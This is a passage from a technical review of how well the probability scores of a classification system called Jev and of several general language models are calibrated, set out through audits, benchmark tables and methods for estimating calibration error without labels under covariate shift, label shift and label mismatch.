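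Deußer and colleagues partly corrected the problem by choosing a separate threshold for each label on 1,000 labelled examples. This raised F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.499 to 0.748 on unfair terms of service. The median threshold for the 28 emotions was 0.86. Choosing thresholds this way made no difference on the contract clauses, because the scores didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to help.

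### Police reports of road crashes

Audits of a single domain have fewer labels, but the auditors can control the quality of those labels. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to answer 16 yes/no questions about Texas police officers' written accounts of crashes, such as whether the account mentions drugs, phone use or an animal. Three trained coders read 400 of the accounts without seeing Jev's scores and judged what each text stated. Rafe and Das weighted the resulting 2,416 usable judgments to match the mix of scores in a random sample of 150,000 accounts.

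Jev's ECE was 0.023. Only 2.7% of the right answers were yes, so a program that always returned 0 would have had an ECE of 0.027. By this measure Jev was hardly better calibrated than that program, though it was far more informative, with a Brier skill score of 0.83. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, so an analyst who added up the scores to estimate how many crashes involved each factor would overcount by about 80%.

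The calibration slope was 1.63 and the intercept was −0.82. By that fitted line, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a true frequency of about 0.4%, a score of 0.5 to 31%, and a score of 0.9 to 94%. The scores weren't extreme enough at either end, whereas Jev was overconfident on the multiple-choice datasets. Most accounts don't mention any given factor, so most scores are near the bottom, where they are too high, and this raises the average score.

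Rafe and Das reduced the ECE from 0.023 to 0.007 with Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and a slope. They fitted it on half of the accounts and measured the result on the other half, over 50 random splits. They also fitted a separate correction for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 yes cases, and calibration improved on ten of them. The judgments had taken about 3.4 hours per coder, which is little time for a system that might score five million accounts.

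No correction can undo the rounding of Jev's scores. In 2.4 million answers to yes/no questions, Jev never returned a score below 0.01, although its Choice probabilities are often exactly zero. Because of this minimum, the average score for something that happens in one account in a thousand must be at least ten times too high. In the clearest case, pregnancy, Jev scored 0.12% of accounts above 0.5, but its average score was 1.18%, most of which came from accounts at the minimum score.

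Rafe and Das gave the same accounts and criteria to two general models and asked them to state a probability. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate of the three systems, with an F1 of 0.967, but had the highest ECE, 0.028. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest F1, 0.885, and by far the lowest ECE, 0.003. Jev was between them on both measures, with an F1 of 0.908.

### Medical questions

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, a general model that reasons before it answers. Jev returned probabilities directly, while GPT-6 Sol wrote them in its reply. The AUROC again measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

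| Benchmark | Accuracy, Jev / GPT-6 Sol | ECE, Jev / GPT-6 Sol | AUROC, Jev / GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,373 exam questions (MetaMedQA) | 74.8% / 82.7% | 0.063 / 0.146 | 0.845 / 0.801 |
| 500 questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 78.4% / 78.2% | 0.141 / 0.141 | 0.766 / 0.732 |
| 915 published diagnostic cases (DiagnosisArena) | 59.8% / 82.4% | 0.105 / 0.084 | 0.645 / 0.768 |

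On the exam questions, Jev was clearly better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol. Jev gave 0.9 or more to 52.9% of its answers, and 93.4% of those were right. GPT-6 Sol gave 0.9 or more to 93.2% of its answers, and 85.9% of those were right. But GPT-6 Sol's most confident 53% of answers, selected with a higher threshold, were right 94.2% of the time, slightly more often than Jev's. This was because GPT-6 Sol got more answers right overall and its scores ranked them well enough. So Jev's better calibration would mainly help a user who has no labeled data for setting a threshold.

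On the diagnostic cases, the two systems' ECEs of 0.105 and 0.084 weren't significantly different, but GPT-6 Sol's scores were more useful than Jev's. Jev gave a score of 0.9 or more to only 17.3% of its answers, and almost a quarter of those were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.645, so no threshold would have produced a reliable group of answers. GPT-6 Sol gave 0.9 or more to 71.1% of its answers, and 91.1% of those were right.

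### Judging whether a robot succeeded

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained an open vision-language model on 52,598 recordings to judge, from ten video frames and a written instruction, whether a robot completed its task. Despite its name, RoboJev is not a TypeSafe product. It isn't strictly zero-shot, but Chen's tests directly measure how far a good calibration result generalizes.

The ECE was 0.032 on 268 new attempts by the SO-101, a robot arm that also appeared in the training data. It was 0.148 on 459 attempts from labs and robots that the robot-specific training didn't include, and the Brier score rose from 0.033 to 0.162. Discrimination declined less, with AUROC falling from 0.993 to 0.890. Chen had fitted a temperature on separate validation data, but this evidently didn't keep the scores calibrated on the new labs and robots.

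The model's scores there underestimated how often the robots succeeded. A change in base rates could explain part of this, since 57% of the attempts in the new places succeeded, compared with 41% of the SO-101 attempts. If that were the only difference, a score of 0.5 that was right for the SO-101 would need to rise to about 0.65.

### Overconfidence in general language models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis plan for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They gave six sets of English questions to 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Llama 3.1, all of them now superseded. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers but were right 79% of the time.

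The average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. All but the smallest Llama were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension, which they found easy. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly, but confidence is only a noisy guess at accuracy and responds less. Confidence therefore falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

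Hard and easy question sets usually differ in subject and format too, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the actual probability for any prediction, so the comparison doesn't depend on a small sample of deaths. The questions range from easy, such as predicting within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, to nearly hopeless, such as predicting within one year for a young adult. The best possible predictions would be right 56.8% of the time on average.

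| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the prediction was right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence from the easiest to the hardest possible question | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two groups predicted almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference between them is in their confidence. A value near 1 in the last row would mean that a model's confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with an average confidence of 79.8% in predictions that were right 53% of the time. The reasoning models mostly lowered their confidence when the target got narrower. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, stated confidence across the 11 models was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%.

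Reasoning may not explain all of the difference in overconfidence between the groups, because they differ in other ways too. The chat group includes Claude Haiku 3 and a small Llama with eight billion parameters, and the prompts asked all the models to think step by step. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on and off. Its ECE was 0.146 with reasoning and 0.145 without on the exam questions, 0.141 and 0.140 on the research abstracts, and 0.084 and 0.097 on the diagnostic cases. Reasoning may help most where a model can work out the probability, as with life expectancy, and do little where the model either knows a fact or doesn't.

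### When the labels are wrong

All these tests except LifeEval treat a recorded label as the truth. Suppose that a yes/no system is perfectly calibrated and that a tenth of the recorded labels are wrong at random. Among cases with a score of 0.95, the records will show yes with a frequency of

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

and the system will look overconfident by nine points. More data won't help, because the error is in every batch of labels. A system that scored these cases at 0.86 would look perfect, although it would be underconfident. Random mistakes pull every observed frequency towards the middle, so they make confident systems look worse and timid ones look better.

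Emotion probably has this problem. Its labels come from the hashtags that writers attached to their own posts, and a reader often can't tell which hashtag the writer chose. Jev, Qwen and Gemma got 58.5%, 57.1% and 56.9% of the labels right. Gemma is 20 to 30 points behind Jev on several other datasets, so these similar scores suggest that the labels limit accuracy. In a similar case, the research abstracts, one human annotator reproduced the reference answers 78.0% of the time. Jev and GPT-6 Sol both came within half a point of that, and both had an ECE of 0.141. An unknown part of an ECE of 0.279 or 0.141 therefore comes from the dataset.

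Mistakes in one direction have a different effect. Texas police also fill in a form with fields for drugs, phones and so on, and they often leave out things that their written account mentions. Rafe and Das scored Jev against both the form and the human coders. For drug involvement, Jev's agreement beyond chance was 0.48 with the form and 0.96 with the coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ECE was nearly the same, at 0.020 against the form and 0.023 against the coders. Most of the ECE comes from the many accounts with low scores, where the form and the coders nearly always agree that the answer is no. Testing only against the form would have given roughly the right calibration error but a badly wrong estimate of accuracy.

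Testers can avoid bad labels by keeping only the clear cases, but then the test doesn't show how well the system handles unclear ones. Rafe and Das excluded 49 judgments that the coders disputed or found unclear. Chen also tested RoboJev on 200 videos from the robotics community and got an ECE of 0.027, but only after setting aside the 65 videos in which the one human annotator couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. A good system should give a score near 0.5 in such cases, and users will send it those cases too.

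### When the model may have seen the questions

Public datasets have been on the internet for years, often with the answers. If a model memorised some of those answers in training, it will get those questions right with high confidence, so its scores will look better calibrated than they would on new questions. For example, a model that has memorised three quarters of a test and has an ECE of 0.10 on the rest will have an ECE of about 0.025 on the whole test.

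That is Jev's ECE on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and there is some reason for suspicion. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev doesn't write out any working before it answers. Yet it got 94.3% right in MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects, such as algebra and physics, and 91.3% in the others. Qwen and Gemma did much worse in the calculation-heavy subjects than in the rest. Qwen got 74.7% against 83.0%, and Gemma got 54.6% against 69.8%. Jev also did worse in these subjects on C-Eval, a Chinese exam set.

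Deußer and colleagues ran two checks for memorisation. Moving every answer to a different letter left Jev's accuracy at 94.3%, so it hadn't memorised the answer letters. Hiding the question and showing only the options cut accuracy to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it hadn't memorised sets of options. Neither check can detect memorised pairs of questions and answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would detect them, but they left that for later work. They consider exposure in training the most plausible explanation and treat Jev's results on old English benchmarks with caution. The medical benchmarks have the same problem, since their questions and answers were public before either model came out.

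### One wording and one version

Deußer and colleagues used a single template per dataset, but one of their side experiments shows how much the choice of template can matter. It used FrozenLake, a small computer game in which a player crosses a frozen lake towards a goal and may slip sideways into a hole on any move. The best move can be calculated exactly, so there is no label noise. Jev chose a move from the same 500 positions under three versions of the request.

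| Request | Share of best moves | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and map | 32.0% | 0.398 |
| The same, with advice to prefer moves that can't slip into a hole | 37.0% | 0.170 |
| Each option lists the squares where the move may end | 62.4% | 0.084 |

The advice barely improved the moves but cut the ECE by more than half, because Jev's average confidence fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. Listing the outcomes improved both. Between the first wording and the last, the ECE fell almost fivefold. (In full games, a program that moved at random and gave every move the same probability had an ECE of 0.030, better than Jev under any wording.)

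Results can also be stable across prompt wordings. Two teams tested Jev on the research abstracts with their own prompts and found ECEs of 0.129 on 1,000 questions and 0.141 on a subset of 500.

Versions also change quickly. The calibration results for Jev in the large benchmark and in the crash and medical audits all describe version 1.13. Chen ran both 1.13 and 1.14 on the robot recordings but didn't test their calibration. AUROC rose from 0.936 to 0.975 on the SO-101 but stayed at about 0.84 in the unfamiliar places, so an update can improve results in one setting and not in another. Deußer and colleagues published their requests and all of Jev's raw responses, so anyone can send the same 346,009 requests to a later version and compare the scores.

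## Estimating calibration error from unlabelled inputs

Public datasets may not resemble a user's own niche, but the user normally has plenty of inputs from it. A support team, for example, has thousands of old tickets that it can score with Jev for almost nothing, but it lacks the correct labels. Several methods estimate calibration error without labels, but each depends on an assumption that the user can't confirm from unlabelled inputs.

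### Why inputs and scores are not enough

If the 1,000 yes/no answers from the earlier example are unlabelled, with 400 scored 0.9, 200 scored 0.5 and 400 scored 0.1, the same inputs and scores are consistent with very different ECEs. If yes is the right answer for 360, 100 and 40 cases in the three groups, the observed frequencies match the scores and the ECE is 0. If the right answer is no for every case scored 0.9 and yes for all the rest, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.82.

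The inputs and the system's scores are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both (or, if it uses random numbers, the same estimates with the same probabilities). Every number is at least 0.41 away from either 0 or 0.82, so the method is off by at least 0.41 in one of the worlds. Always answering 0.41 without looking at the inputs would do as well in the worst case. More unlabelled inputs wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

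The second world is far-fetched, but the argument also applies to realistic pairs. Niches A and B had ECEs of 0.04 and 0.12 but identical mixes of scores, so someone who saw only the scores would have to report the same ECE for both.

Labelled cases from another population (the source) don't change this unless something connects that population to the niche (the target). Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the equivalent result for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if you know exactly what the source looks like and how common each input is in the target, you can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if some assumption leaves a single possible relation between the target's inputs and labels.

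It is often impossible to tell from the data which assumption is right. Suppose half of last year's labelled mail was spam, and 80% of the spam but 20% of the genuine mail contained a link. A filter that gives messages with a link a spam probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.2 is perfectly calibrated on that mail. This year, the share of messages with a link falls from 50% to 35%. This could be covariate shift, where people send different kinds of message but a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before. It could also be label shift, where a smaller share of mail is spam but spam and genuine mail each look the same as before.

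| This year's mail | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with a link | 35% | 35% |
| Share of spam | 41% | 25% |
| Spam among messages scored 0.8 | 80% | 57% |
| Spam among messages scored 0.2 | 20% | 8% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |

Both explanations fit the labelled mail and the unlabelled mail exactly. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. They conclude that any method that gives the right error rate under one kind of shift will give a wrong one under the other.

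### The cost of having no labels

Two theorems from 2026 quantify how missing labels affect systems that return prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels, built to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) considers methods that have no labels from the target but must reach 90% there whatever the relation between inputs and labels. It proves that, in the worst case, their lists contain on average at least 90% of all the options. With ten options, that is at least nine labels per list. For example, if the right label is one of the ten picked at random, a list of k labels contains it with probability k/10, so the average length must be at least nine to reach 90%.

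*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires 90% coverage for each class separately. It also compares two cases with the same labelled source data and the same target inputs. In the first, a class occurs in only one region of the inputs. In the second, it also occurs in another region, where its scores are poor. A method that must work in both cases has to include the class in its prediction sets for that other region, which in the first case only makes the sets larger.

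They then count the target labels needed to set the right threshold for each of K classes to within a tolerance ε. The total is proportional to K × log K / ε², and they prove that in hard cases no plan that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can succeed with fewer. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels, and going from 10 classes to 100 takes 20 times as many. These results assume that the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way. Han and colleagues stress that label-free guarantees remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or some other known link to the source.

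### Why average confidence is no substitute for accuracy

The average confidence on unlabelled inputs is a correct estimate of accuracy only if the system is already calibrated on average, which is part of what the user wants to find out. The estimate is wrong by exactly the average overconfidence. For the 1,000 answers, the average confidence is 82% and the true accuracy is 78%, so the estimate is 4 percentage points too high. Using this estimate to check calibration would show no average overconfidence in any system, because it would compare the average confidence with itself.

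Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, does not assume that the scores are calibrated. Suppose a system is right on 800 of 1,000 labelled source tickets. The tester finds the threshold that exactly 800 of their scores exceed, say 0.72. If 650 of 1,000 unlabelled target tickets score above 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 65%. If that estimate is right and the average confidence on the target is 0.80, the top-label ECE there must be at least 0.15. In tests on image and text datasets, the method's accuracy estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

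The method assumes that a score's position relative to the threshold indicates correctness equally well in both populations. If a system makes new mistakes in the target with high confidence, just as many scores exceed the threshold, so the estimated accuracy stays high, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

Estimating accuracy is also no easier than estimating calibration. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) proves that for yes/no questions, a perfect method for any one of three tasks would solve the other two: calibrating scores on unlabelled data, estimating the share of yes cases (called quantification), and predicting accuracy.

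The average of calibrated probabilities is the share of yes cases. Conversely, a tester who could find the share of yes cases in any group could find it among the inputs scored 0.9, and that share is the right probability for that score. A tester who knows the system's accuracy on its yes answers and on its no answers can also calculate the share of yes cases. In the running example, the system answered yes 600 times and was right 73.3% of the time, so 440 of those cases are yes. It answered no 400 times and was right 85% of the time, so another 60 are yes, for a total of 500.

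The proofs require a method that gives decent estimates on any subset of the target, not only on the whole. They also show why using a method for one task as a shortcut to another carries over its assumptions. For example, averaging Jev's probabilities gave a poor estimate of the share of "neutral" sentences in financial news because Jev wasn't calibrated on them. Moreo adapted established methods for each task to the other two, and the adapted methods often performed as well as specialised ones.

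### Weighting labelled cases under covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs differs, labelled source cases can stand in for the target once the tester corrects the mix. This is importance weighting. Each source case gets the weight

w(x) = (how common input x is in the target) / (how common it is in the source)

and the frequency of yes at each score becomes the total weight of the yes cases divided by the total weight of all cases. Pampari and Ermon derive this in a few lines. The ratio between the target and source probabilities of an input with its label is the ratio for the input times the ratio for the label given the input, and covariate shift makes the latter 1.

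Among messages the filter scored 0.7, the school has labels for 100 offers, 90 of them spam, and 100 invoices, 50 of them spam. Among the wholesaler's messages with that score, 10% are offers and 90% are invoices. Dividing these shares by the school's 50% for each type gives an offer a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and an invoice 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted spam frequency is (0.2 × 90 + 1.8 × 50) / 200 = 54%, which is the wholesaler's true frequency, although nobody has labelled its mail.

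Real inputs don't come sorted into kinds, so the tester has to estimate the weights. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input probability g of coming from the source, that input's weight is (1 − g) / g. For an offer, g = 0.83, so the weight is about 0.2. The second classifier also has to be calibrated, but the tester can check this because they know which population each input came from.

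Weighting becomes imprecise when the source contains few cases of a kind that is common in the target. The effective number of cases is roughly the number of unweighted cases that would give the same precision. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Offers and invoices among the school's 200 labels | Weight of an offer | Weight of an invoice | Effective number of cases |
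| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 122 |
| 180 and 20 | 0.11 | 9 | 25 |
| 198 and 2 | 0.10 | 90 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the estimated frequency is 9%, 54% or 99% if neither, one or both of the two invoices are spam. If the school had no invoices, their weight would be undefined, and the estimate from the remaining labels would be 90%. Pampari and Ermon cite a variance bound that grows with the distance between the two populations. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or that the tester knows them exactly.

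Park and colleagues assume such a limit and keep their estimates within it. This makes the estimate less variable but can also hide miscalibration. If the maximum weight is 10 and one of the two invoices is spam, the estimated frequency in the last row is 70%, so a filter that is overconfident by 16 percentage points looks perfectly calibrated.

Their experiments used weights to fit a temperature without target labels, but measured the ECE with the target's true labels, which a user wouldn't have.

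| Source and target | ECE without correction | Temperature fitted on the source | Temperature fitted with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits from US post to MNIST handwritten digits | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% |
| MNIST handwritten digits to house numbers in street photos | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| Office objects, from camera photos to Amazon's pictures | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% |

Weighting greatly reduced the error in the first case, but in the second it did worse than ignoring the shift, and in the third both corrections nearly doubled the error. In the second case, almost all the weights were close to zero, so very few source images counted, and the ECE varied by about nine points between runs. A user could detect part of this failure without labels by repeating the estimation and computing the effective number of cases. Park and colleagues did better in the second and third cases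 (8.6% and 21.3%) by also training the network to represent source and target images alike, but this requires access to the network's internals, which a closed system doesn't offer.

When covariate shift holds and the weights are moderate, the method can work well. In a simulation in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), a classifier had an ECE of 0.023 on the target. Recalibrating it on source labels alone raised the ECE to 0.047, and recalibrating with weights lowered it to 0.017.

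Calibration can carry over to a new population even if the mix of inputs changes. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift the frequency at a given score stays the same exactly when the inputs with that score have the same average true probability in both populations. If the wholesaler got lottery scams instead of the school's offers, and 90% of those were also spam, the filter would be as well calibrated as before, although every weight would be useless. To use this condition without target labels, Dong and colleagues train another classifier on source labels to estimate the true probabilities, but its estimates may also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

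Even large samples and moderate weights can't reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If 80% of the wholesaler's invoices were spam instead of 50%, the weights and the estimate of 54% would be the same.

### Reweighting by class under label shift

If only the base rates differ, the tester needs one weight per class instead of one per input. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach. The example of mail with fewer links shows the steps.

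The tester first estimates the target's base rate, b, which is the share of spam in this year's mail. The filter gave a score of 0.8 to 80% of last year's spam and 20% of last year's genuine mail, and it gives 0.8 to 35% of this year's mail. So 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.35, which gives b = 0.25. Spam made up half of last year's mail, so each spam message from last year gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

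The next step is to find the frequency at each score. Of 1,000 labelled messages last year, 400 were spam with a score of 0.8, which corresponds to 400 × 0.5 = 200 this year. The filter gives that score to 350 of every 1,000 messages this year, so the estimated frequency of spam is 200 / 350 = 57%. The same calculation at 0.2 gives 50 / 650 = 8%. Comparing these with the scores gives the ECE of 0.16 in the table above. In general, the estimated frequency of a class at a given score is

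(weight of the class) × (share of source cases with that score and class) / (share of target cases with that score)

Popordanoska and colleagues tested this on star ratings for Amazon reviews and on photos of wild animals. The table shows class-wise calibration errors based on squared gaps, multiplied by 100.

| Model and task | Error on the source | True error on the target | Estimate without target labels |
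| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, star ratings | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| BERT, star ratings | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| DistilBERT, star ratings | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| ResNet-50, animals | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| ViT-Large, animals | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

The calibration error on the source data was a poor guide to the error after the shift, and the estimates were much closer. But the researchers created the shift by discarding test cases until every class was equally common, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held.

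*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) recalibrates a model without target labels by choosing the temperature that minimises the estimate. On the reviews, the average error of four models was 19.2 before correction, 6.1 with a temperature fitted on source labels and 3.4 with LaSCal. An older method that recalibrates on the source and then adjusts the base rates did slightly better, at 3.1. LaSCal also did better than the source temperature on reviews by new users and photos from new camera locations, where the inputs changed along with the base rates.

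On images of possible tumours, the estimator's results were too high with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, and the researchers estimated that it needs about 4,000. They also found that the class weights became unreliable when a class had fewer than 20 labelled source cases.

The estimate can be wrong without any sign if the typical members of a class change. If covariate shift caused the fall in links, for example, the filter is still perfectly calibrated, but the estimator gives an ECE of 0.16. Some violations of label shift are detectable. If only 10% of messages had a link, the equation would give an impossible spam share of −17%. Having many distinct scores allows more such checks, because under label shift the target's scores must be a mixture of the source's scores for each class. But a good fit doesn't confirm label shift, as the mail example shows.

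### When source and target define the labels differently

The estimators above also assume that both populations use the same labels. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) report a case where they don't in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*. They trained a classifier on a cohort of patients whose tumours doctors had sorted into six subtypes, then tested it on two cohorts labelled under a five-subtype standard that leaves out "claudin-low".

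On one of these, with 987 patients, the classifier called 75 tumours claudin-low, and all 75 counted as errors. The researchers estimated the cohort's base rates with a standard method that needs no labels. Starting from a guess at the new base rates, it applies the base-rate correction to every probability, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. It estimated that 7.5% of the tumours were claudin-low, although the true share under the five-subtype standard was 0, because the scores alone look the same whether a class is rare or doesn't exist.

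Removing the claudin-low option and renormalising the other five probabilities raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7% and improved the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.291. But the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.056, so someone who checked only the ECE would have preferred the mismatched six-option version. In the other cohort, with 266 patients, the same change lowered the ECE from 0.084 to 0.036.

Merged labels are harder to notice than missing ones. In a simulation where one common subtype was recorded under a similar subtype's name, the classifier's accuracy was a respectable 79.4%, but correcting for the merger would have added 12 points. Liu and colleagues also tested six ways of detecting missing classes from predictions alone, using 720 simulated cohorts. The best method identified the exact set of missing classes 55% of the time, and falsely detected a missing class in 17 of the 120 cohorts that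 had none. They advise reading the list of labels in the cohort's documentation.

A company has the merged version of this problem if it files sales pitches as genuine mail but borrows labels from a company that files them as spam. Both companies use the labels "spam" and "genuine", so the documentation would not show the difference unless it also included their definitions. The estimators would measure how well the filter matches the other company's definition of spam.

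### Which labelled cases a user has

The owner of an ordinary classifier already has source data, the labelled examples used to train and test it, but the user of a closed zero-shot system has to find labelled examples elsewhere.

Public datasets are one possible source of labelled examples. Deußer and colleagues published their requests and Jev's responses, and the datasets contain the right answers. But a dataset is useful only if its question and options mean the same as the user's. Labelled film reviews may help someone who classifies restaurant reviews, but not someone who looks for void contract clauses.

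Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, calibrate on several labelled populations together, so that an unseen target is more likely to resemble one of them. On pictures of household and office objects, their method's ECE was 8.86 percentage points lower than that of methods that use unlabelled target data. This approach might work for Jev's multiple-choice answers, which were overconfident on 20 of 22 datasets, but it is less promising for yes/no questions, where the errors went in opposite directions on different tasks.

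A company's own records are usually a better source of labels. If staff routed last year's tickets by hand, their decisions are labels for the company's own inputs under its own definitions, although staff make mistakes too. The company can then check whether this year's tickets differ in their mix, their base rates or both. It may also know the cause, such as a new product or a service outage, and the cause is often the only evidence for choosing between the estimators.

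Doula's method suits a company that has labels for one form of input but not another, such as images from an old sensor but not from its replacement. It uses unlabelled pairs, in which both sensors recorded the same thing, to learn how to convert the old sensor's images into the new sensor's form, and the converted images keep their labels. Similarly, a company with labelled English tickets could translate them into German and test the system on the translations. Translated tickets differ slightly from real German ones, so Doula compares the model's uncertainty on converted and real inputs and enlarges the prediction sets if uncertainty is higher on the real ones. This works only if the model is also less certain when the target is harder, which the unlabelled inputs can't confirm.

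The user also has to score the source cases with the same system version, wording and options as in the niche. At the price Deußer and colleagues paid, this costs less than three cents per thousand cases.

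## Checks that need no labels

The estimators in the previous section use labels from another population. Other checks need no labels, because arithmetic or logic determines the right probability, or at least what a set of probabilities must add up to. These checks can prove that some scores are wrong, but they can't measure a niche's calibration error, because inputs and scores alone don't determine it.

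### Questions whose probability can be calculated

Suppose a tester tells a system that a bag holds 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow token, and that someone has drawn one at random. The probability of red is 12/20 = 0.6, so a score of 0.9 is off by 0.3. The tester can find this error from one case without seeing the token, whereas with ordinary labels they would need many cases with similar scores.

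Riccardo Porcedda built Sys1Cal-v1, a set of questions with known probabilities, for *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*. A program picks the probability of a proposition at random and writes a text from which a reader could work it out. The 92 problems are of six types, from plainly stated probabilities and counts to Bayes' rule and chains of Bayesian updates. Each comes in several equivalent versions, for a total of 365 items. For example, one version might describe 800 objects called "zor" and 200 called "nif", another might use 80,000 and 20,000, and a third might list 40 and 10 in a table. The chance that a random object is a zor is 0.8 in all three.

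Porcedda sent each item to Jev ten times in each of three forms: a yes/no question, a Choice between "True" and "False", and a Score question with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". For the Score question, the probability of the proposition is the average of the ten levels, treated as evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and weighted by Jev's probabilities. The measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. With two outcomes, it is the absolute difference between the stated and the true probability. The baseline was SemIf, an open model that answers only Choice questions.

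| System and question type | Average distance from the true probability | Average distance between equivalent versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, yes/no | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.371 | 0.117 |

If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a program that always answered 0.5 would have an average distance of 0.25 from them. Jev's Choice answers were hardly better than this baseline, and SemIf's were much worse.

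### Does Jev hide an "I don't know"?

Jev's Choice answers leaned towards "True", and Porcedda proposes that they leave out a third possibility, "uncertain". Suppose Jev's Score answer puts the probability of "true" at 0.400, and that 0.367 belongs to "uncertain" and 0.233 to "false". If a Choice question drops the uncertain part and renormalises, "True" gets 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233) = 0.632. In general, a Score answer of m would become a Choice answer of

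m / (1 − u), where u = m^α × (1 − m)^β

Porcedda chose α = 0.53 and β = 1.01 so that the Score answers would predict the Choice answers as well as possible. Inverting the formula turned a Choice answer of 0.632 into 0.400 and reduced the average distance to the true probabilities from 0.236 to 0.120. The fit didn't use those probabilities, so this is decent evidence for the shape of the curve.

Correcting the probability from 0.632 to 0.400 can change a decision. Suppose a wrong action costs 100 and passing the case to a person costs 45. At 0.632, acting as if the proposition were true has an expected cost of 36.8 and looks like the best choice. At 0.400, the same action has an expected cost of 60, and acting as if the proposition were false becomes the best choice, with an expected cost of 40.

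One could also keep the uncertain part and read the answer as a range, here 0.400 to 0.767. The true probability was on average 0.069 away from the range, but widening a range can reduce this distance. The ranges averaged 0.29 wide, and a program that always gave the range 0 to 1 would have a distance of 0.

Porcedda warns that the explanation describes Jev's answers and proves nothing about its internals. The formula takes all the uncertain probability away from "false", so a plain bias towards the word "True" would fit it just as well. A second set of tests also makes a hidden third answer less likely. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, tested 13 systems on 100 bags of coloured tokens, with a yes/no question for each of the four colours and a Choice among them. The figures are average distances from the exact probability.

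| System | Yes/no questions | Choice question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 0.001 | 0.161 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.034 | 0.210 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| d1 | 0.136 | 0.224 |

Jev 1.13 also did badly on a Choice among colours, where no option means true or false, so part of the problem probably came from how it handled Choice questions in general. Version 1.14 nearly removed the error.

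### Does failure on stated odds predict failure elsewhere?

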